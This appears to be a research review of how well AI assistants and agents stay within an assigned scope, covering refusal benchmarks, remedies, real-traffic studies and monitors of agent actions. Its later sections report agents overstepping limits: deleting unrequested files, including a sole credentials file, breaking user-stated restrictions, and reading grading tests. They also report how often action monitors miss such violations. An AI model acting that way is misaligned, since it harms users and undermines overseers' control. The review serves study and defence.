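| Llama-3.3 70B | 100% | 70% | 4% | 54 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 100% | 25% | 2% | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (closed) | 100% | 95% | 95% | 97 |
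| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 95% | 100% | 99% | 97 |
| GPT-5 (closed) | 99% | 98% | 63% | 89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (closed) | 97% | 99% | 37% | 80 |
| GPT-4o mini (closed) | 65% | 98% | 93% | 77 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (closed) | 100% | 8% | 78% | 60 |

Llama-3.3 70B almost never refused a legitimate question, but it answered 30% of the direct exam questions and 96% of the reworded ones. Mistral 24B refused far more of both kinds of exam question, but it also refused 27% of legitimate questions. Mistral scored slightly higher than Qwen-3 235B, but a bank that rarely sees deliberate misuse would surely prefer Qwen, which refused 1% of legitimate questions.

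The score can also mislead at the lower end. Llama-3.1 8B rarely refused anything, but it refused 25% of direct questions and less than 1% of legitimate ones, so it could tell them apart to some extent. Yet a model that refused half of all questions at random would score 50, more than twice as much as Llama.

Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on every measure, so a filter would have added little for some 2025 models on questions like these. The older Claude 3.5 Haiku answered most of the plain exam questions but refused most of the disguised ones. Perhaps the disguise looked suspicious, though the study doesn't test this.

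Models that write out their reasoning before answering did worse on average. Across seven sizes of Qwen-3, the average score in English was 44 with reasoning and 55 without. However, two sizes scored higher with reasoning, 4B and 30B. The 30B reasoning version scored 89, higher than the two models the abstract calls the strongest. At these two sizes, the reasoning version was a separate model, while the other five sizes each used one model in two modes, so training may matter more than reasoning itself.

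The weakness appeared in all three languages, but most models refused more of the reworded questions in Chinese and Hindi than in English. Qwen-3 235B refused 29% of them in English, 40% in Chinese and 62% in Hindi. Some of the published scores for these languages look wrong. Lei and colleagues report that the score for Gemma-3 12B, a Google model, fell to 13.90 in Chinese, but the score calculated from its acceptance and refusal rates is about 39.

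A model that had answered one out-of-scope question was also more likely to answer the next. The researchers tested this with an HR assistant, starting each conversation with a reworded question that the model was likely to accept. Llama-3.3 70B's refusal rate then fell from almost 100% to 53% for direct questions, and from 69% to 3% for reworded ones. A separate check that reads only the latest message would avoid this problem, but it could misjudge messages that make sense only in context.

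Exam questions are a poor stand-in for real off-topic use, because people who exploit a shop's chatbot ask for code or essays and rarely send multiple-choice questions. The legitimate questions were multiple-choice too, which may have made some models refuse them more often than they would an ordinary customer's. The screening was also loose, because a small model compared each exam question with only one randomly chosen assistant before the researchers put it to all 21. Some questions may therefore have been close to an assistant's subject.

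### Changing the prompt

A deployer's easiest remedy is a better system prompt. Lei and colleagues divided a system prompt into eight parts and added them one at a time. With the first three parts, which in the sample prompts describe the assistant's role and permitted tasks, Llama-3.3 70B refused 20% of direct out-of-scope questions. Adding the forbidden tasks raised this to 33%, rules for resisting manipulation raised it to 73%, and a sentence to use when declining raised it to 85%. The last two parts, examples and a summary, lowered it to 71%. The model accepted more than 96% of legitimate questions throughout. A pharmacy that writes only "You help customers with refills" therefore leaves out the instructions that seem to matter most, at least for this model.

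The researchers also tried adding an instruction after each user message, because a system prompt may lose influence once the model has read a long request. One version, P-ground, tells the model to return to its system prompt. The other, Q-ground, tells it to restate the request in its shortest form before responding to it.

| Model | Score, no remedy | Score, Q-ground | Score, P-ground | Legitimate accepted, no remedy | Legitimate accepted, P-ground |
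|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 54 | 77 | 95 | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen-3 30B | 65 | 83 | 92 | 85% | 86% |
| GPT-5 | 89 | 92 | 92 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80 | 84 | 71 | 97% | 57% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 64 | 58 | 51 | 74% | 37% |

With P-ground, Llama-3.3 70B refused 85% of reworded questions instead of 4%, and it refused hardly any more legitimate ones. Gemma-3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also refused many more reworded questions, but they refused so many legitimate ones that their scores fell. Mistral 24B improved in English, but in Chinese it accepted only 30% of legitimate questions, down from 75%. The paper's conclusion that the remedies work "without materially compromising helpfulness" is therefore true of only some models. A deployer would need to test both versions on its own model and in its customers' languages.

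The full wording of both remedies also requires the model to output yes or no before it answers. In effect, the agent acts as its own LLM judge, and some of the gain may come from making that decision explicitly.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, tried to strengthen the system prompt without adding any words. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The Cambridge team calculated the scores twice, once with the deployer's system prompt (z_sys) and once with a default prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant" (z_def). The model then chose its next token using

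softmax(z_sys + α(z_sys − z_def))

If α is 0, the model behaves normally. A larger α favours tokens that are more likely under the deployer's prompt than under the default prompt, including the opening words of a refusal.

The team tested five open-weight models on a sample of the OffTopicEval questions. With Qwen-2.5 14B, setting α to 2 raised the average refusal rate for out-of-scope questions from 39% to 63%, but acceptance of legitimate questions fell from 89% to 75%. At the same setting, Llama-3.1 8B refused an average of 56% of out-of-scope questions and also 56% of legitimate ones. Its refusals no longer separated the two groups overall, even though its operational safety score had risen from 18 to 49.

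In Dong and colleagues' table, acceptance of legitimate questions fell for all five models each time they raised α, so the setting works much like a threshold. They write, however, that acceptance stayed stable or even increased.

### Forbidden requests within the agent's subject

OffTopicEval's exam questions were mostly far from the assistants' subjects. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Compass*, tested requests much closer to the agent's job. They invented eight organisations, including a healthcare provider, a bank and a car maker, and gave each one lists of permitted and forbidden topics. The healthcare assistant was allowed to give clinic locations and help with bookings, but not to diagnose symptoms or adjust doses.

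Seven models from 2025 or earlier received these rules in a system prompt. On average, each model correctly handled at least 97% of plainly permitted requests but correctly refused only 13% to 40% of plainly forbidden ones. GPT-5 had the lowest average for forbidden requests, although it had refused 98% of direct exam questions in OffTopicEval. In the healthcare scenario, it correctly refused one of 60 forbidden requests.

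Strict scoring probably accounts for part of this. A response to a forbidden request counted as correct only if the assistant declined to answer substantively, so an assistant that offered general information and recommended a doctor could fail without having diagnosed anything. Some forbidden requests may also have included a permitted part, because the researchers didn't filter out such requests. Even so, the results suggest that a pharmacy shouldn't expect a model to refuse a request for a diagnosis just because it refuses questions about astronomy.

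Later models have been tested with more flexible scoring. *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) focuses on messages that fall under several rules at once, such as one that asks about both a refill and swollen ankles. The right response is often to answer one part and decline the other. For each message, the researchers specified what the response had to include and leave out, and a language model checked both.

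They created 30 imaginary companies and 900 such messages. Five models also received matching messages that involved only one rule each, and made errors on 2% to 4% of them. On the combined messages, the error rate across nine models ranged from 16% for GPT-5.5 to 49% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Combined messages were longer, but length alone doesn't explain the increase, because the longest quarter of them produced about as many errors as the shortest quarter.

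About 40% of the messages tested scope directly by mixing a permitted request with a restricted one. The error rates on these were:

| Model | Errors on mixed requests |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46% |

A model failed if it answered the restricted part or withheld the permitted part, so an error could be either a miss or a false alarm.

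These rates don't predict how often a deployed assistant would fail, because the researchers designed the messages to expose errors. In a two-model comparison, the error rate was 32% with their full method and 4% when a model wrote the messages from the raw rules instead. GPT-5.5 did best on messages it had written itself, which may have helped it. The true rates could also be higher, because the model that judged the responses missed 30% of the errors that people found in a sample.

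The judge, a second model that checked the answers, found only 26% of the errors when it received the company's full list of rules instead of instructions for the particular message. A deployed judge would normally have only the general rules, because nobody can write instructions for each message in advance.

### Training a model to refuse

A deployer with access to a model's weights can train it to refuse. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, compared several ways of doing this at IBM:

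- **System prompt:** The prompt names the permitted tasks and tells the model to answer everything else with "I cannot answer that." The other methods also use this prompt.
- **Fine-tuning:** The model learns from examples of correct answers to permitted requests and refusals of other requests.
- **Preference training:** The model sees an answer and a refusal for each request and learns which one to prefer. The study used a method called direct preference optimisation.
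- **Probe:** A small network reads the model's internal activations and decides whether to accept the request. The model itself doesn't change.
- **Circuit breakers:** Training pushes the activations for forbidden requests to a right angle with their original direction, while keeping those for permitted requests close to where they were. The model then tends to produce gibberish when it receives a forbidden request.

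They also tried fine-tuning followed by circuit breakers. The probe resembles the activation method in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* but, unlike that method, needs labelled examples of out-of-scope requests.

The main comparison used Mistral 7B and two scopes. One permitted six kinds of language task, such as summarising text and judging the sentiment of a review, and the model learned to refuse mathematics and simulated program execution. The other scope swapped the permitted and refused tasks. "Familiar" requests were of a kind the model had been trained to refuse, while "unfamiliar" ones were general knowledge questions and everyday requests, such as asking for a recipe.

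The table shows the percentage of requests refused, averaged over the kinds of task in each group.

| Method | Language scope: permitted | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Maths scope: permitted | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 10 | 70 | 42 | 16 | 33 | 28 |
| Fine-tuning | 1 | 95 | 28 | 0 | 99 | 52 |
| Preference training | 1 | 100 | 54 | 1 | 100 | 78 |
| Probe | 19 | 100 | 91 | 4 | 100 | 93 |
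| Circuit breakers | 10 | 100 | 79 | 16 | 100 | 96 |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 7 | 100 | 54 | 26 | 100 | 64 |

Every training method worked on familiar requests, but fine-tuning generalised badly. With the language scope, the fine-tuned model refused only 28% of unfamiliar requests, fewer than the model refused with just a system prompt. It seems to have learned to refuse mathematics and programming rather than everything outside its scope. Qian and colleagues saw the same pattern in their intent classifiers.

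The probe and circuit breakers were much better on unfamiliar requests but had more false alarms. Circuit breakers refused the same share of permitted requests as the system prompt, because the method is designed to leave the model's behaviour on those requests unchanged. Results also varied widely between tasks, so small gaps between the averages in the table mean little.

Yunis and colleagues kept the number of refusal examples at 2,048 but drew them from more kinds of task, and the fine-tuned models became much better at refusing unfamiliar requests. The number of examples mattered less, as most methods worked well with as few as 128. Fine-tuning was the best method overall when the examples were varied. Circuit breakers did better when there was little variety, although small changes in the length of training could make their performance vary widely. The pharmacy would probably get better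 results from 100 refusals spread over recipes, code, travel, homework and medical advice than from 2,000 refusals of Python requests.

Fine-tuning a model for many scopes at once may be harder than fine-tuning it for one fixed scope, as was done with the IBM models. OffTopicEval trained two models on 2,000 examples from ten assistants to teach them to follow any assistant's scope. Gemma-3 27B's score fell from 64 to 58. Qwen-3 4B's fell from 51 to 9 because it almost stopped refusing direct out-of-scope questions.

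The IBM team also trained models to perform a single task within a category, such as summarising news but no other kind of text. This is the study's closest test of near misses. Most of the training methods worked if the requests that models were trained to refuse included other tasks from the same category. Without such examples, only circuit breakers (with or without fine-tuning) and the probe did well. However, each task in the dataset comes with its own written instruction, so a model could recognise a task from its standard wording, which it couldn't do with a customer's question about swollen ankles.

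No method was close to perfect against adversarial prompts. Circuit breakers and the probe held up better than fine-tuning or the system prompt, but the probe kept refusing permitted requests. All the models had at most eight billion parameters and came out in 2024 or earlier, so current models would probably follow the system prompt more reliably. The study is better evidence of how training generalises than of how often a model would need that training.

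Training also makes a scope harder to change. If the pharmacy later allowed questions about side effects, it could just edit a sentence in a system prompt or an LLM judge's instructions, but it would have to retrain a fine-tuned model. A probe falls in between, since the pharmacy would need new labelled examples but would retrain only a small network.

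## Evidence from real user traffic and deployed systems

GovTech's trained classifiers scored 0.99 on requests written by language models. Real users write less predictably, and researchers must decide which of their messages are out of scope before they can count a check's errors. The few studies that have done this found much higher error rates.

### A bank's own queries

In *Fence*, Kumud Lakara, Ruibo Shi and Fran Silavong of JPMorgan Chase built an off-topic check for a chatbot that answers common questions about a cash-management product. They took in-scope queries from the chatbot's logs and had language models invent the off-topic ones:

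1. A generator receives some real queries and a written definition of the topic, and writes off-topic queries.
2. A second model, the discriminator, receives a real query and an invented one, guesses which is which and explains its guess.
3. An optimiser rewrites the generator's prompt to remove whatever gave the invented queries away.

The cycle repeats until it reaches a set limit or further changes stop helping. The team then trained two small models on 250 real in-scope queries and 250 invented off-topic ones. They were Gemma-3-1B, a Google language model, and Nomic, an embedding model with extra layers for classification. For comparison, the team prompted OpenAI's GPT-5.2 without training it.

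The test set contained only real queries that people had labelled, 154 as in scope and 46 as off-topic. The table gives accuracy and macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for off-topic and in-scope queries. The paper does not include the last two columns, which show the counts that fit its rounded figures.

| Check | Macro F1 | Accuracy | Off-topic caught (of 46) | In-scope wrongly flagged (of 154) |
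|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, trained | 0.66 | 0.76 | 21–23 | 22–26 |
| Nomic, trained | 0.54 | 0.73 | 8–9 | 15–18 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.45 | 0.72 | 2 | 11–13 |
| Gemma, untrained | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0 | 0 |

The untrained Gemma has the highest accuracy, 77%, because it passed all 200 queries and 154 of them were on-topic. Passing every query gives a macro F1 of 0.44, which makes that the baseline, and GPT-5.2 scored barely above it. The trained Gemma was clearly the best check, but it missed about half of the off-topic queries, and about half of its flags were wrong.

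Strangely, GPT-5.2 flagged about 8% of the in-scope queries but only 4% of the off-topic ones, so a query it flagged was less likely than average to be off-topic. The small sample can't explain the gap between the two models. With 46 off-topic queries, the trained Gemma's true recall could plausibly be between 34% and 62%, but GPT-5.2's is unlikely to exceed 15%.

The prompt is a more likely cause. The researchers had another language model write all the prompts so that their own prompt-writing skill wouldn't affect the comparison. But a deployer who uses an LLM judge can revise the scope description after seeing the judge's mistakes. The trained models had also learned from 250 real in-scope queries. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of training over an automatically written prompt, and a carefully written prompt might have done much better.

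The labels may have contributed too. If an annotator marked a question about an unsupported cash-management feature as off-topic, a judge with only a general description of the topic would have no reason to flag it. The paper gives no examples from the test set and doesn't report how often annotators agreed, so readers outside the bank can't tell how many of the 46 queries were nearly on-topic or had debatable labels.

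The quality of the invented queries also mattered a lot. When the team trained a model on queries from a single pass of the generator, without the discriminator's feedback, macro F1 fell to 0.45, which implies that the model caught only about 2 of the 46 off-topic queries. The model may have learned to recognise machine writing instead of off-topic content, because every in-scope training query was real and every off-topic one was machine-written. It would then accept nearly all the real queries in the test. The discriminator's feedback makes this shortcut harder to learn.

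The same method worked far better at detecting prompt injection (attempts to override a chatbot's instructions). On 581 real queries to a different JPMorgan application, the trained Gemma had a macro F1 of 0.92, compared with 0.73 for GPT-5.2. Attempts to override instructions often have recognisable wording in any application, while what counts as off-topic depends on the chatbot.

### Requests to other live assistants

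Telepathy Labs, a company in Zurich, runs a dialogue system that handles tens of thousands of interactions a day. Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, labelled 6,492 real utterances from it by hand and tested a cascade:

1. A small, fast classifier picks the most likely intent.
2. A second method compares the utterance's embedding with those in the training data and gives a high uncertainty score if it looks unfamiliar.
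3. If the score is above a threshold, a language model (Llama 3.1 8B) chooses between the classifier's three most likely intents and "out of scope".

The team fine-tuned the language model without collecting any out-of-scope examples. Instead, they paired in-scope utterances with three wrong intents each and trained the model to answer "out of scope". These examples resemble near misses because the utterances come from the system's own subject area.

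When every utterance went to the language model, fine-tuning raised out-of-scope recall from 40% to 70%. Precision stayed at about 51%, so false alarms also rose, from roughly 380 to 680 for every 1,000 out-of-scope utterances. The share of in-scope utterances assigned the right intent still grew from 77% to 86%, because the fine-tuned model confused supported intents with each other less often.

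A cascade saves compute by sending fewer utterances to the language model, but it misses any out-of-scope utterance that the first stage doesn't pass on. On requests to Curekart, an Indian seller of fitness supplements, between 70% and 96% of out-of-scope requests reached the language model, depending on the threshold. At the threshold that sent the fewest requests to the language model, recall therefore couldn't exceed 70%, however good the model was.

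The Curekart requests come from *HINT3*, for which Arora, Jain and colleagues (2020) collected queries that three live chatbots received over 15 days. They found that intent classifiers did significantly worse on these queries than on datasets written by paid workers. The table compares Zaera's cascade with an earlier two-step method from *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*.

| Chatbot | Out-of-scope recall, earlier method | Out-of-scope recall, cascade | In-scope accuracy, earlier method | In-scope accuracy, cascade |
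|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOFMattress (mattresses) | 72% | 84% | 77% | 76% |
| Curekart (supplements) | 78% | 74% | 74% | 83% |
| Powerplay11 (online gaming) | 95% | 75% | 41% | 56% |

On Powerplay11, the earlier method caught 95% of out-of-scope requests but handled only 41% of in-scope ones correctly. It still had the higher overall F1, 0.74 against 0.71, because about 68% of the test requests were out of scope. Zaera and colleagues point out that a method that fails most legitimate users has little practical value.

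### Keywords inside an LLM prompt

In March 2026 Tattle, an Indian civic technology organisation, tested two prompts for describing the scope of charities' chatbots. One listed keywords, such as "scholarships in India", and the other added a written definition of each. The keyword version isn't word matching, because a language model makes the decision and is instructed to go by meaning and intent, "not exact keyword matches".

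The messages came from pilots of a higher-education chatbot and a maternal-health chatbot, in English, Hindi and a mixture of the two. Tattle's researcher wrote between a third and a half of them to fill out the set, so only part of the test used real traffic.

Tattle calls an in-scope message "positive", so its false positives are out-of-scope messages that the check missed, and its false negatives are false alarms. The fairest comparison tests both prompts on the same 54 education messages. Based on the published precision and recall, the keyword prompt let through about 12 out-of-scope messages, and the final prompt, which included definitions, let through about 2. False alarms rose from about 3 to about 5.

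That final version also listed forbidden topics, such as solving mathematics problems, so the definitions may not explain all of the improvement. An earlier list of forbidden topics seemed to make the results worse, although Tattle had also changed the messages. Tattle revised its prompts while looking at errors on many of the messages it later used for scoring, so the final figures are somewhat optimistic.

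The maternal-health chatbot had more near misses because many medical questions can sound as if they are about pregnancy. The first keyword prompt failed to stop a question about determining a baby's sex. After Tattle added "exclude sex determination", the judge wrongly rejected half of the in-scope messages, up from a fifth, though the second test set was slightly larger. With definitions and a list of excluded topics, it rejected about a quarter. Some of the wrongly rejected messages contained grammatical mistakes or Hindi in Roman letters, which suggests that unusual wording can mislead a judge, just as it can mislead a word list.

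Tattle considers misses worse than wrongly rejected questions for the health chatbot, because a miss could let the chatbot give medical information that nobody prepared it to give. A user whose legitimate question is rejected can rephrase it. Similarly, the pharmacy could respond to an ambiguous message about swollen ankles by asking whether the customer wants to know about a refill.

### What deployed systems report

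NIER Engineering, an Italian company, uses similarity checks in an assistant for railway engineers. The assistant answers questions about three technical specifications, one of them 701 pages long. Russo, Bombini and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks*, describe two checks:

- **Before answering:** The system finds the passages closest to the question and averages their cosine similarity to it. If the average is below 0.3, it rejects the question.
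- **After answering:** The system compares the answer with the same passages. If the average similarity is below 0.5, it withholds the answer.

The first check depends on how well the search works. Suppose the system finds one useful passage with a similarity of 0.6 and two poor ones with 0.1 each. The average is 0.27, so the system rejects the question even though it found the right passage. Using the highest similarity instead would avoid this, but a single accidental match could then let an unrelated question through.

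Five testers put 108 questions to the first version and reported that the refusal message sometimes appeared when it wasn't needed. Most of the questions came from a set that engineers had written about the specifications, so the test could reveal false alarms but very few misses. Testers saw an improvement after the company added word-based search to the existing search by meaning and rewrote the assistant's instructions. Russo and colleagues say they chose thresholds strict enough to exclude most undesirable behaviour, but they give no rates for misses or false alarms.

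The Protein Data Bank's help desk filters questions with an LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, instead of similarity checks. The permitted topics include structural biology methods in general, so a question can pass even if the documents don't answer it. As a second safeguard for those cases, the main model has instructions to say when the passages it has received are insufficient.

*RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* gives no error rates for the filter and reports only a preliminary internal evaluation, which found that the system handled common questions effectively. The help desk collects star ratings and comments, which might reveal questions the filter wrongly refused. But a salesperson who gets a helpful reply is unlikely to report that the filter should have blocked the pitch.

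Britain's GOV.UK Chat answers questions from government guidance. Its language model sorts each message into a category, such as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that the guidance can answer, and then chooses a suitable kind of response, according to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). A request for advice gets a constructive reply instead of a bare refusal. The system also uses simple pattern matching. It rejects questions containing an email address, phone number or card number, according to DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, the official record of how the system works.

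In two pilots of GOV.UK Chat, over 10,000 people asked roughly 26,000 questions. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) puts the latest answer rate for in-scope questions at 88%. The remaining 12% is an upper limit on false alarms by the scope check, because some of those questions may have gone unanswered for other reasons, such as ambiguous wording. The report doesn't give the share of out-of-scope questions that the system answered. DSIT notes that the developers measure the precision and recall of their classifiers, but the record doesn't include the results.

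*Persona Guardrail* reports that Uber's LLM-based scope check detected 93.5% of out-of-domain messages, compared with 57.3% for a generic LLM guardrail. Uber measured both rates on its own benchmark, not on labelled customer traffic. The check is now in production, but the share of messages it blocks there is a poor measure of its errors because that share includes both correct and incorrect blocks.

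Uber's way of introducing the check would suit other deployers. The check first runs in "shadow mode", observing real traffic without blocking anything, and Uber extends the allowlist to cover legitimate requests it had missed. Before turning any customers away, the pharmacy could learn this way that they write "it still hasn't arrived".

### How the share of out-of-scope requests affects precision

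As in the pharmacy example, precision falls when out-of-scope requests are rare. Let π be their share of the traffic, r the check's recall and f its false-alarm rate. Then

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

The table applies this to a check with 95% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate that screens 10,000 requests. The third row uses the share of off-topic queries in JPMorgan's test set, and the last uses the share in Powerplay11's.

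| Out-of-scope share | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 5% | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 23% | 2,185 | 385 | 85% |
| 68% | 6,460 | 160 | 98% |

If only 1% of requests are out of scope, then to keep 85% precision the check would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.17%, or roughly 17 in every 9,900 legitimate requests.

The ratio r / f makes it easier to compare checks across test sets. A flag multiplies the odds that a request is out of scope by this ratio, which is 19 for the check in the table. For JPMorgan's trained Gemma, the derived counts give a ratio of about 3. If 1% of the bank's queries were off-topic, about 3% of the model's flags would be correct. GPT-5.2's ratio was about 0.6, so a query it flagged was less likely to be off-topic than one picked at random.

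There is no typical out-of-scope share to use in the formula. JPMorgan doesn't say whether its 23% reflects the chatbot's traffic or the way the team assembled the test set. In Telepathy Labs' test, the published error rates imply that at most about 18% of utterances were out of scope. The share can reach 68%, as it did for Powerplay11, when a chatbot supports a short list of intents and every other question counts as out of scope. A pharmacy that counts every medical question as out of scope will find a higher share than one that counts only requests for Python.

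When out-of-scope requests are rare, measuring their share and the check's recall from a random sample of traffic takes a lot of reading. If 1% of requests are out of scope, the check in the table passes 9,410 of 10,000 requests, and only 5 of those are misses, meaning out-of-scope requests it failed to flag. A random sample of 1,000 passed requests would usually contain at most one miss, and someone would need to read nearly 19,000 to find about ten.

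Reviewers can save time by concentrating on requests that scored just below the threshold, much as Blair and Maron looked for missed legal documents where they expected to find them. But they will then overlook requests that the check passed by a wide margin. If the pharmacy's check gives a question about swollen ankles the same score as an ordinary refill request, a reviewer who reads only borderline cases will never see the question, and the estimate of recall will be too high.

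## Detecting off-task actions by agents that use tools

The tests on real traffic examined what users wrote, but an agent with tools can also go off task after a proper request. Detecting this requires checking the agent's tool calls. A tool call consists of a function name and arguments, which may be just a file path, a web address or a number. A vocabulary check therefore has few words to match, and many of them come from the tool's developers rather than the customer.

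### One call under two assignments

Suppose the pharmacy lets its assistant cancel orders as well as take refill requests. A customer with two open orders sends one of these messages:

- "I ordered my tablets twice by mistake. Please cancel the second order."
- "Is my second order ready yet?"

In both cases, the agent looks up the second order and then calls `cancel_order(48213)`. The call is in scope for the customer who ordered twice, but it is out of scope for the customer who asked whether the order was ready and could leave them without tablets.

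A foreign-word list containing "cancel" would block the call both times, and a domain-word list containing "order" would pass it both times. An embedding model, a trained classifier or an LLM judge couldn't tell the two calls apart either if it read only the call, because it would receive the same 19 characters each time. Messages rarely pose this problem, because two messages that ask for different tasks usually differ in some word, even if they share a subject.

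*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with payments. An agent should be able to call `send_money` if the user wants to refund someone, but not if the user wants a summary of an inbox. A policy fixed in advance must either allow the call in both cases, which exposes the second user to theft, or forbid it in both, which blocks legitimate refunds. *Contextual Agent Security* (2025) gives a similar example with email. Forwarding a message can be appropriate when the user has asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails, but not when the user has only asked it to categorise them.

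### Making actions visible

A check can examine only recorded actions, and an agent's own log is incomplete. When an agent runs a script, the log shows the command that started it but not the files the script opened or the servers it contacted.

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) ran each agent in an isolated virtual machine and logged the network traffic and system calls of every program the agent started. System calls are the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file. AgentSpy condenses each run into counts of the commands, files and servers the agent used. In one run, a single entry in the agent's log corresponded to 35 connections to Crossref, a database of academic publications.

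The researchers gave 77 tasks to three models, three times each. They kept the 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs passed every test, so the results themselves gave no sign of trouble. Two of the researchers then read AgentSpy's reports and marked 16 of the 88 (18%) for activity unrelated to the task:

- 8 involved network access that the task didn't call for.
- 6 involved reading the tests that would grade the task.
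- 5 involved exploring the computer.

Some combinations appear in more than one group. The paper says the activity was "mostly" unrequested network access, but that group contains exactly half of the 16 combinations. A combination counted if any of its three runs contained unrelated activity, so the share of individual runs with such activity was between 6% and 18%. One model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, accounted for 11 of the 16 combinations.

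The two reviewers used evidence from AgentSpy to decide what was unrelated. They initially agreed on 87 of the 88 combinations, but some of their decisions are debatable. For example, they marked an agent that had to find fabricated citations in a bibliography for searching the web with DuckDuckGo, which the task hadn't specified. A web search is a natural way to check whether a publication exists. Because server names are fixed strings, a list of permitted servers could have flagged the search automatically, but it couldn't have determined whether the search was part of the task.

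Bühler and colleagues also tested fixed rules, such as a ban on reading private keys or contacting unlisted servers. In 50 runs, the rules caught 14 of the 18 harmful behaviours that agents carried out and raised no false alarms. In all four misses, the agent had changed a project's settings inside the folder where it had permission to work, and the same change would be normal in some other tasks.

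Another way to make actions visible is to compare files before and after a run, as *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) did with coding agents. In 24% of cases on file-management tasks, smolagents, an open-source agent running GPT-5, deleted files it had not been told to delete. The comparison shows that a file is gone, but the researchers knew the deletion was unrequested only because they had set the task. For less clear-cut behaviour, such as making unnecessary changes to the computer's software, they gave an LLM judge the agent's log and the task's requirements.

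### When agents overstep stated limits

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents overstep limits the user has spelled out. Its 30 tasks are authorised security tests of simulated websites. Each task hides a secret code, and an agent can reach it only by doing something the user has ruled out. In one task, the agent may read a help desk's tickets but mustn't change who owns them.

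The researchers ran each task with no limits, with limits in a casual message, and with limits in a formal document. Eight models attempted every version three times, for a total of 2,160 runs. The 720 runs without limits measured ability, since there was nothing to violate. In the other 1,440, an agent that submitted the code had certainly overstepped. An LLM judge read the agent's actions in the runs with limits where the agent didn't submit the code.

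The table shows the results. The two columns for casual and formal wording come from combining the published overall rates with the published differences.

| Model | Found the code, no limits | Violations, casual | Violations, formal | Violations, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81% | 36% | 24% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% | 64% | 67% | 66% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 68% | 53% | 61% | 57% |
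| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% | 46% | 44% | 45% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54% | 37% | 33% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 44% | 39% | 40% | 39% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 12% | 24% | 25% | 24% |
| Trinity Large | 12% | 10% | 17% | 13% |

Formal wording made almost no difference overall. Opus 4.8 overstepped 11 percentage points less often with it, but Qwen and Trinity overstepped more often, and 30 tasks are too few to tell whether any of these differences is real. Nemotron and Trinity may have overstepped rarely partly because they were less capable, since they rarely found the code even when nothing was off limits. But ability doesn't explain all the variation between models, because Opus was the most capable and overstepped less than half as often as Sonnet.

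These rates are probably higher than a deployer would see, because no task offered a permitted way to succeed. The judge was also too strict. An expert checked 100 of its verdicts and confirmed only 36 of the 50 violations it had reported, but found none that it had missed. Correcting for the judge's errors changes the range across models from 13–66% to 4–62%.

Stating limits matters more when an agent can finish its job within them. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on harmless tasks, using pairs of prompts that were identical except for a block of text stating what the user had authorised. Anthropic's Claude Code never overstepped with the block, but did so in 17.1% of runs without it. In one task, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, but `.env.old` holds the only copy of the credentials for a live system. Three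 of the four agents in the study's illustration deleted that file. The researchers chose tasks that would separate careless agents from cautious ones, so the 17.1% isn't an estimate of how often Claude Code oversteps in ordinary use.

### Searching for a known string

In ScopeBench runs where the agent never submitted the secret code, the judge found 331 violations. Caldwell and colleagues calculated that word matching, in this case searching each run's record for the exact code, would have found only 46 of them. In the other 285, the agent overstepped without obtaining the code, so there was nothing to match. Even if 28% of the 331 findings were wrong, as the expert's check suggests, the search would have found only about a fifth of the real violations.

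The code was also an ideal search term, because it was unique to each run and an agent could obtain it only by going outside its task. A real deployment has no such marker, so the check would need a longer list covering every forbidden server, account and operation for each assignment, including alternative names for the same server. The check would still have to account for context.

### Checks that see the assignment

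Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) found in *ScopeJudge* that judges caught almost no violations when they saw only a fixed policy, and that most caught far more when they also saw the user's request.

A check that doesn't see the user's request can also block too much. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a version of its check that saw the agent's tool calls but not the user's messages. This version missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. In the pharmacy example, a judge that reads only `cancel_order(48213)` would likewise either pass too much or block too much.

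The version that Anthropic adopted reads both the user's messages and the tool calls. It is an LLM judge that applies written criteria to each action before the action runs, though Anthropic calls it a classifier. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls. Because the first sample had only 52 actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

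If only one call in 1,000 oversteps, most calls the judge blocks will still be legitimate. But a false alarm does less harm here than in a customer chat, because the agent receives an explanation and can usually find another way to do the job. Since August 2026, the judge has been on by default for several Claude Code subscription plans, as Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced.

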